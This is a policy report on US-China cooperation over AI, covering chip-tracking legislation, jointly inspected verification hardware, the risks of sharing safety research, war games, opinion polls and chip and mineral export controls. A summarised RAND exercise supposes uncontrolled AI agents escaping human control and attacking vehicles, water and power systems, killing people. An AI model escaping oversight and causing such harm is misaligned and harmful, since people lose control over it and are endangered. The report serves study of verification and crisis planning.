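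Delay checks need neither, but Beijing can't easily confirm that a chip has nothing else inside, because a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and its maker also supplies much of the software that controls it. The fear of remote control had some basis in American politics. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, had planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. In Farrell and Newman's terms, chips that report their location offer Washington a panopticon, and the ability to switch them off offers it a chokepoint.

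China therefore has more to fear from hidden features in American chips the more it depends on them. It can respond by making its own chips, buying smuggled ones with the tracking disabled, or doing without. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Fear of hidden access may have contributed, though Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers. Transformer warns that compulsory tracking could push other countries towards Huawei too, leaving fewer chips in the American system, although Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

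### The bills before Congress

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress introduced in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November Congress was considering whether to add it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

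The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including delay checks, site inspections and company statements. Exported chips would have to carry or use one of them within a year, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which might give a smuggler time to bring missing chips back before a visit. Rehman has no legal training, but random or short-notice inspections would clearly be harder to cheat.

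The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

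Supporters have tried to answer the charge that the bill would create backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill forbids kill switches and spyware. But the clause it cites only bars reading the bill as *requiring* them. That is weaker than a ban and unlikely to reassure Beijing.

The bill also covers only chips in foreign countries, but American companies own most of the world's AI compute and keep much of it in the United States. An agreement on training would have to cover those chips too, and China would want its own evidence of where they were.

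### Hardware that both sides could inspect

American companies design most AI chips, so the United States would have much more reason than China to trust a mechanism built into them. Baker and colleagues regard untrusted suppliers as one of the most serious problems for on-chip verification. Their alternative is to put the monitoring in separate devices that both governments have examined. Such a device needs much less computing power than an AI chip, so either country could probably make it with older equipment. It would also be easier to check for hidden circuits.

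Baker and colleagues propose publishing the designs, scanning the circuits of finished devices and comparing the two. Researchers still have to develop a reliable way to compare them. Each government could take home a random sample of devices to cut open. A sample of 300 would very probably reveal a hidden circuit present in 1% of the devices, but the chance would be just 3% if only one in 10,000 had it. Sampling therefore works much better against a backdoor in every device than against one meant for a particular data centre. To make targeting harder, the two governments could mix all the devices after manufacture and assign their destinations by lot.

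If a mechanism can limit a chip as well as report on it, whoever controls the mechanism could shut down a country's AI systems in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects each country from the other, but if a cheating government's approval is required, it can veto its own punishment. Rivals might more readily accept devices that only report and leave penalties to governments.

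### What remains trackable as China makes more chips

A registry that began at TSMC would miss chips made in China, which for now are a small share of the total. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. China's top developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI.

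Even a small share of the world's chips can be enough for a violation. A B300 performs a little over twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so even the low estimate for Huawei equals about 140,000 H100s, enough for four forbidden runs at once. If China's factories stayed outside the registry, China could keep every promise about its imported chips and do the forbidden work on chips it made itself.

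Outsiders can estimate Chinese production from the lithography machines and memory that China has bought, but they don't know what share of the chips work. Suppose they know that a factory processed 10,000 wafers with 60 AI processors on each. The factory made 120,000 working processors if the share is 20% and 240,000 if it is 40%. If each processor is half as fast as an H100, the difference equals 60,000 H100s, or nearly two forbidden runs. The estimates will also become less accurate as China replaces foreign machines and memory with its own, because foreign suppliers will have fewer sales to report.

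China's advanced chipmaking is also concentrated, with SMIC well ahead of other Chinese foundries, so monitors might need to cover only a few sites. But China would have to let them in, and an accurate count would reveal how many of SMIC's chips work. The United States would want that information to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

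## Expert assessments: which safety research and computing rivals could share

Many of the inspection methods an agreement would need don't exist yet, and Beijing has little reason to trust devices that American engineers design alone. If engineers from both countries developed the methods together, each government would know what it was accepting. Scientists could also pool their work on making AI safer. In both cases a rival might learn something it could use elsewhere, and the risk depends on the topic. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk across four areas of research.

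### How the four areas compare

They chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters. Verification covers ways to check claims about AI systems and chips. Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard form for reporting AI accidents. Infrastructure means shared computing and software, and evaluations are tests of what models can do. The table shows how they rated four risks in each area.

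| | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

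A joint project to develop a method for proving how much compute a training run used is unlikely to speed up AI development, because measuring a run doesn't make the resulting model better. The project also gives a rival little if the partners agree beforehand what the method will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare such an agreement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

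Other secrets are harder to protect. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of existing chips to build monitoring into them, and anyone who tests it in a working data centre may see the centre's security systems. A separate device that works with any chip would avoid some of this exposure. A partner might also plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

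These are mostly the risks of developing a method. Using it on a rival's real training runs could expose much more, so a good rating for joint research doesn't mean either government would accept the inspections.

If the same partners designed a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the test wouldn't advance AI much by itself, although developers often compete to raise their scores on a hard new test. But it could help a rival in two ways. First, testers have to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Second, a government that wanted a hacking model could use a good test to measure its progress.

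The questions in such a test draw on specialist knowledge of real attacks, which neither government wants to hand over. If the partners then tested each other's models, each might gain privileged access to the other's systems, though Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a partner could exploit this access completely unnoticed. These concerns apply much less to a test for false or biased answers. The poor rating for evaluations is due in large part to the most dangerous subjects, and rivals could start with others.

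The ratings are qualitative judgements, without probabilities or a rule for combining the columns. None is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals needn't avoid the two riskier areas. The 22 contributors include two RAND researchers but nobody from a Chinese institution. Chinese experts might worry more about backdoors in verification devices.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only risks and leaves benefits for later work, so a proposal to share nothing would be rated minimal risk in every column. Protocols get the best ratings largely because they contain what everyone already knows, which may also limit how much they can achieve.

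### RAND's case for staying away from technical work

RAND also prefers procedures to technical work, and adds agreed warning signs of dangerous behaviour to the topics it thinks fairly safe. Its main objection to technical cooperation is that methods which make AI safer can often make it more capable. It gives three examples:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can teach a model to respect freedom or to promote Communist Party ideology.
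- A test of hacking ability can become training material for a hacking model.
- Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. In a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as China's are.

RAND also worries that making AI safer would encourage China to use it in more dangerous places, an effect that also appears in some formal models of the AI race. Similarly, American officials refused to give Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons partly because they feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

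Incident reporting carries less of this danger, and the United States might learn from it. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system might work.

Part of the disagreement over technical work is factual. RAND wrote that the American side "quite clearly leads" in technical safety. If so, most of the useful knowledge would flow to China. The American lead is less obvious now. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), Stanford's AI Index counted 812 Chinese papers on responsible AI in 2025 and 394 American ones, a sharp reversal from 2024. The number of papers is a poor measure of their quality, and responsible AI also includes subjects like privacy and fairness, so the count doesn't show that China leads in preventing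 loss of control. But it weakens the assumption that the United States would only be giving knowledge away.

Another factual question is how long an American secret would last. RAND thinks Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but that a lead of even a few months could matter. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls can only delay powerful Chinese AI, so the United States should both compete and cooperate. They also suggest that the US government pay for large-scale repairs to security holes in open-source software. China and everyone else could then use the repaired code without the United States sharing any research.

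People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about how much risk to take. Suppose sharing a technique would cut the chance of a shared disaster from 5% to 4% and the American lead from eight months to seven. Someone who thinks a month could decide the contest may refuse, while someone who puts more weight on avoiding the disaster will accept. Bucknall and colleagues leave that choice to governments.

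### The case for a general ban

Some American politicians want to restrict research with China by partner rather than by topic. In May 2026 several members of Congress introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. It would stop American researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026). The newspaper, which is owned by the Chinese state and opposes the bill, reports that the ban would cover co-authored papers, data sharing, staff exchanges and joint supervision of students.

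A ban based on the partner is easier to apply because a university administrator can check a name against a list, while nobody can reliably predict which interpretability paper will lead to a cheaper way of building models. RAND's examples support this argument. But the ban would also stop federally funded work on verification or accident reporting whenever the Chinese partner was on the list. Its supporters have to believe that an occasional leak would do more harm than losing all that useful research.

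The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* calls the belief that isolation protects America's lead "gravely outdated". China is now a scientific leader, so a general ban on collaboration would cut American researchers off from much of the best work and make it harder to see what China is doing. Some researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai want clearer limits on cooperation. They told the South China Morning Post that continuous dialogue and well-defined boundaries between security and development were crucial (Chen 2026, *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*).

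### What scientists already share

American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. They published 9,660 in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. American and British researchers came second with 3,560. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) puts the total for the past decade at more than 46,000, using data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory.

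The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* counts a paper as joint between two countries if its authors work at institutions in both. A paper by researchers in New York, Oxford and Beijing therefore counts once for each of the three pairs of countries, even if the Beijing contribution was small. The data also miss many Chinese-language papers and are incomplete for recent years.

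Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, found that 141 of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, involved both American and Chinese laboratories. That was 2.7% of the total, compared with 134 out of 4,497, or 3.0%, the year before, so joint work grew slightly but more slowly than the conference. Across all the sciences, by contrast, the Quincy Institute found that co-authorship between American and Chinese researchers had fallen by about 20% in recent years.

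Knight also found that 106 of the Chinese papers featured Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Knowledge can therefore cross the border without any joint project, and a ban on co-authorship would not stop that.

Most of these joint papers are about AI in general, of which safety is a small part. Bucknall and colleagues found that most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Since 2017, those that do have had Chinese co-authors more often than British ones. RAND's worry about capabilities therefore applies at least as strongly to research that scientists have been publishing together for years. A new project on verification would add little to this joint research, though an opponent of sharing could reply that there is already too much of it.

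Cooperation between scientists is also easy to damage. In 2026 NeurIPS appeared to bar some Chinese participants (The Wire China, *The AI Science Separation*, 2026). Four days later the organisers apologised and said they had meant to apply only a sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists. CAST, an influential Chinese science association, still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists' work, so Chinese researchers have less reason to submit them.

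### Joint tests and the Singapore Consensus

Governments share much less than scientists do. Their main forum for comparing tests of AI models is a network of safety institutes, founded in 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

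The network has published three joint tests. The first, a pilot in November 2024, used testing software from Britain and Singapore. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, in February 2025, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Its subjects included fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

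The network's members mainly aimed to agree on how to test models. Two institutes can give the same model different scores because one lets it make more attempts or use better tools, and common methods reduce such differences. In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, get a model's best performance and record the results.

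The United States is not named as a participant in either of the 2025 tests, but it hosted the network's December meeting in San Diego. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. So the network lets the United States compare methods with allies, but it doesn't bring together the two countries that build most frontier models.

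Even allies keep some information from each other. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their methods as openly as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. If the members think this necessary among themselves, a joint cyberattack test with China is unlikely soon. A language test would be a much easier start, because it needs people who know each language and culture but would reveal little sensitive information.

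China now has an organisation that could be a partner for such work. RAND argued in January 2025 that the lack of an official Chinese safety institute needn't prevent contact, because several Chinese organisations already did similar work. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) reports that universities and research bodies launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network the following month. Some of its members have direct government ties. These ties help their work reach Chinese officials, but also make Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the state's.

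Individual scientists from both countries have gone further. Singapore's government hosted a conference in April 2025 that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. China Focus counts 88 signatories from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers. The document divides safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

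Agreement on what to study lets scientists in two countries compare results without a formal joint project. But the signatories spoke for themselves, and scientists who attend a safety conference are likely to agree that safety matters. The Consensus doesn't commit any government to fund or share the research.

China Focus argues that research cooperation has survived political tension because it doesn't need government money or permission. But this independence also means officials may ignore the results. The independence is only partial, since a law like the SIRA Act would apply to any American project that used federal funds.

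### A shared cluster or a joint laboratory

Some safety research requires experiments on very large models, and few universities can afford the chips. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international research cluster that several states would build and run together, much as European countries do with the particle physics laboratory CERN. Members could also test verification methods there, where a failure would do much less harm than one during an inspection of a military data centre.

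Bucknall and colleagues don't say where the cluster should be. Its location matters because the host could cut off the other members:

- If it were in the United States, Washington could lock Chinese researchers out within hours. Beijing would also suspect American agencies of reading everything they uploaded.
- If it were in China, Washington would have to license the export of advanced chips, and they would keep working for China after a dispute.
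- A third country such as Singapore would be easier for both to accept. The chips would probably still be American, however, so Washington could stop repairs and replacements, and China might fear hidden features.

The cluster's size would limit what a member could gain by misusing it. If it had 2,000 H100s running at the efficiency assumed in the earlier calculation of a forbidden run, using all of them for 90 days would provide about 6% of the 10^26 operations needed. A complete run would take four years, which is too long to be useful. The whole cluster would add only about 0.2% to the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies already own. Researchers could still use it to study very large models, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fit in the memory of about 25 of the chips, before allowing for working space.

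A member could still use the shared cluster to do harm, for example by training an existing open-weight model further to write malicious software. If that took 10^22 operations, the cluster could finish in under four hours. The operators would therefore have to check what each job was for as well as how much computing it used. Both sides could approve jobs in advance, keep complete logs and re-run a sample of the jobs. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a member is more likely to be caught misusing a shared system than its own.

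These checks can't stop researchers from taking home what they learn, which is probably worth more to a rival than the computing time. The members would have to decide in advance who could see which results. They could publish verification tools, since both governments need to trust them, and leave each country to do its own research on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They could also restrict the cluster to open-weight models, so that no company had to upload its secrets. The researchers would then usually study models a few months behind the best ones, and might miss dangers that appear only in the best ones.

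A joint laboratory would pool scientists as well as chips. The scientists would learn from one another's habits and mistakes, including things nobody writes down, so it would be harder to limit what each side gained. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which three researchers put forward in 2023. MAGIC would develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else in the world. In theory, no member could then use the laboratory's discoveries to get ahead. But this would work only if governments could enforce the ban, so they would need to solve the verification problem before the laboratory could help them with it.

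Large joint projects can also be slow. ITER, a fusion energy experiment whose members include the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule. Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies are on course to overtake it. An AI laboratory delayed that long would be useless for studying current models. A small cluster of ordinary chips in an existing data centre could open much sooner, and the members could close it if they suspected misuse.

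## War games and opinion surveys

Joint laboratories and inspection schemes are useful only if governments choose to cooperate, and no government has yet made that choice with very powerful AI imminent. War games simulate the choice by having people play governments or companies for a few hours and respond to a crisis and to one another.

### Four teams in a race

In the game Intelligence Rising, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn stands for about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort between AI projects. It may keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

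*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 people. In at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Agreements to slow down or build the most advanced AI jointly were rare, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count. Serious negotiations often began only near the end, when one side was about to reach the most advanced AI, and they usually failed for lack of time. When teams did agree, the facilitator sometimes asked each one secretly whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and then agreed on strict verification.

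No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered that option in almost every game and many of the players already knew about the risks.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it finishing. Even a leader that had done careful safety work could provoke an attack, because its rival feared permanent domination. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires a promise that the losing side will keep its independence and its form of government. Such a promise would make losing less terrible, but they could not say what would make the winner keep it.

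Chips also caused conflict. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took TSMC's factories, mainly to get computing power. This set American companies back but didn't stop them, and it made both sides more hostile. In some games China restarted the factories, but Pham and Scholten's account of TSMC's foreign suppliers makes it doubtful that China could do this in reality.

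Some of these results follow from the rules. The designers deliberately let companies race ahead unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments usually fell behind. The facilitator made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification, so the games aren't evidence that verification works. The approaching end of the game may also have encouraged cheating, some of which came in the closing minutes.

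The evidence also comes mostly from the memories of the three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. None of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators noticed that players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but most of those players were from Europe or the United States, so their play is evidence of what Westerners imagine China would do.

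### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND's "Day After" exercises involve more people with government experience. In each one, 10 to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, which changes halfway through. By autumn 2025 the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds.

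*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year. Then an American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Since everyone had the same intelligence reports, much of the disagreement came from how they judged the two dangers.

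In a companion report with the same main title, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players' attitude to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
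- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

The players recognised that they couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A real government might wait much longer to find this out, and by then its forces could already be moving towards Taiwan. An incident channel would help during that week, because China could report that it was under attack too. But the report would help only if Washington believed it, and a guilty government would send the same message.

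Of the 50 players in those four runs, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They all played the American side, so no player could reject their offers on China's behalf or break a promise to them. The exercises are better evidence of what might make American officials consider cooperation than of whether cooperation would succeed.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries: Germany, the Netherlands and France. Dutch officials could have a direct part in a real agreement on chips because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based in the Netherlands.

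### A race for money

Laboratory games are much simpler than war games, but researchers can repeat them many times under the same rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it.

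The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

The paper's rules imply roughly these expected scores for each player in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

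| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones. But a single unsafe step wins the whole prize if the rival doesn't respond, so each player has a reason to be slightly less careful than the other.

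Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general taste for risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe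 again. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

The risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it. A risk shared with the rival might have made both players more careful, or angrier at a reckless opponent. The players had no way to make or enforce an agreement. So the experiment suggests that one side's recklessness may spread to the other, but it doesn't show whether a treaty would prevent that.

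### What Americans say they want

Americans want their country to lead in AI, and many also want international oversight of it. Most of the 2,000 people surveyed in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* thought it important for the United States to be the world leader. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found the same concern about leadership and a strong dislike of Chinese dominance, but its respondents preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI.

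Many Americans also say they would accept slower progress. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until developers had proved it was safe. In an April 2026 poll by the firm Change Research, a majority of voters chose stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead.

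These questions were about American policy, not a treaty with China, so people who support a pause might expect China to pause too, or might not care what China does. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 74% of Americans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. Only 4% of Americans trusted it a great deal. People can want an agreement while distrusting the other side, which is the usual reason for having inspectors. A president would have a much harder time defending a deal that relied on Chinese promises alone.

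Mentioning China can also change people's answers. After the same pollster asked people to consider China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted the fastest possible American development rose to 33%. That is still a minority, but a real campaign against a treaty would repeat the warning for months. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that Americans were three times as likely to think China was ahead in AI as to think the United States was, though many weren't sure. Tests of public models suggest that the United States is ahead. Voters who believe China is ahead may think a joint pause would make China's lead permanent.

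Smaller changes in wording matter too. *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. However, arguments don't always have much effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early survey experiment, showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. Only one clearly changed opinions. It led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, and it made people more likely to see such investment as incompatible with cooperating with China.

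The public is much less willing to sell China chips. In a May 2026 poll covered in OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), seven in ten Americans wanted to ban U.S. companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. Another poll that month by the advocacy group American Compass found that people preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 66% to 12%, but strongly opposed selling China advanced chips.

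A deal that exchanged chips for safety commitments would therefore be unpopular at first. Tariff cuts might be easier to offer, since seven in ten respondents in a poll covered by OPB supported them if China bought more American farm products. But three-quarters of Republicans in the same poll wanted to raise tariffs on China, so even that support depends on how the pollster describes the bargain.

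### Opinion in China and among experts

There is less survey evidence from China, and it is harder to interpret. The Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 people in China between October 2025 and January 2026 for China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026). About 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's security. But respondents also thought the two countries had the most interests in common in trade, global security and technology, the areas where they felt most threatened. They ranked cultural exchange and education lower, though diplomats often treat these as the safe place to start.

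In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, 35% agreed with pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 43% disagreed. When YouGov asked Americans the same question, 58 to 61% were in favour. The comparison is rough because the Chinese respondents were all students, many of whom may hope to work in technology. Yet 61% of the Chinese students thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, so at least some of them must have believed in cooperation without supporting a pause, one of its simplest forms.

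People in China may also give guarded answers, particularly about the United States or their own government's policy. This could bias the results in either direction, because official statements both describe the United States as a rival and call for cooperation on AI, and a cautious person could repeat either message. Public opinion also affects the two governments differently, because Chinese leaders don't have to win a competitive election.

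Specialists would probably have more influence than the public on the details of an agreement. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated their trust in the United Nations to manage AI in the public interest at an average of 1.74 out of 3, compared with 1.06 among the American public. These figures predate today's frontier models, and trust in the UN does not imply trust in China.

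*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in both countries which dangers they expect and which remedies they think would work. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but suggests the survey might reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries' experts.

Such a survey would be more useful if it also stated what a country would have to give up under an agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks in general terms whether people's country should work with others on global problems even if it loses some sovereignty. Researchers could be more specific by describing a different treaty to each group of respondents: one with Chinese inspectors in American data centres, one with only satellite monitoring, and one that also lets China buy more chips. Comparing the groups' answers would show which terms reduce support the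 most.

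## Observed behaviour: trade in chips and minerals, 2022 to 2026

By December 2025, the US and Chinese governments had each spent three years using the other's dependence to put pressure on it, and they had just agreed to pause. That month the US government offered to sell China better chips, but almost a year later China had ordered very few.

### The first controls, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American firms from selling China their best AI chips. The controls also covered chipmaking machines, their parts and chip design software. Washington wanted to keep China from training the most advanced AI, particularly for military use. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the move as a landmark in relations between the two countries.

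China first responded with export controls of its own in July 2023, when it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, the first month of licensing. Shipments then slowly resumed.

The American controls had gaps. They restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as an H100 but had slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials relied too much on this limit and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek later used about 2,000 of them to train the model on which it built R1. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the United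 States had aimed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres.

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they couldn't buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted speech-recognition company, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. The US government knew about this gap for years before acting.

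In December 2024 the United States blacklisted another 140 companies and organisations, most of them Chinese. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that the United States also offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if their own controls matched American ones. The day after the blacklisting, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

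Some minerals still reached the United States despite China's export ban, much as chips had reached China despite American controls. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the months after the ban. Prices were a better sign that China's controls hurt buyers. In 2026, after China had suspended the ban, the IEA found that gallium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Ending a ban doesn't bring prices back down if exporters still need licences and buyers are stockpiling in case of another.

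### Magnets for chips in 2025

In April 2025 President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods. China responded in part by requiring case-by-case licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which let strong magnets work at high temperatures. No other measure on either side had such a large effect so quickly. By May, Chinese magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week.

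The United States had meanwhile stopped sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China. It reversed that decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included the chips in its deal with China over magnets. By August, Chinese magnet exports were above the previous year's level. This is the clearest case of one government using its control over a key supply to get the other to ease its own restrictions.

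### The October clash and the truce

On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published what became known as the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any firm in which that company held at least half the shares. The rule was meant to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries.

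One of the firms affected was Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips and has a blacklisted Chinese owner. The Dutch government took control of the company, saying it feared losing technology to China. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. By the end of October, Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico for lack of parts, although neither Washington nor Beijing had been targeting Honda.

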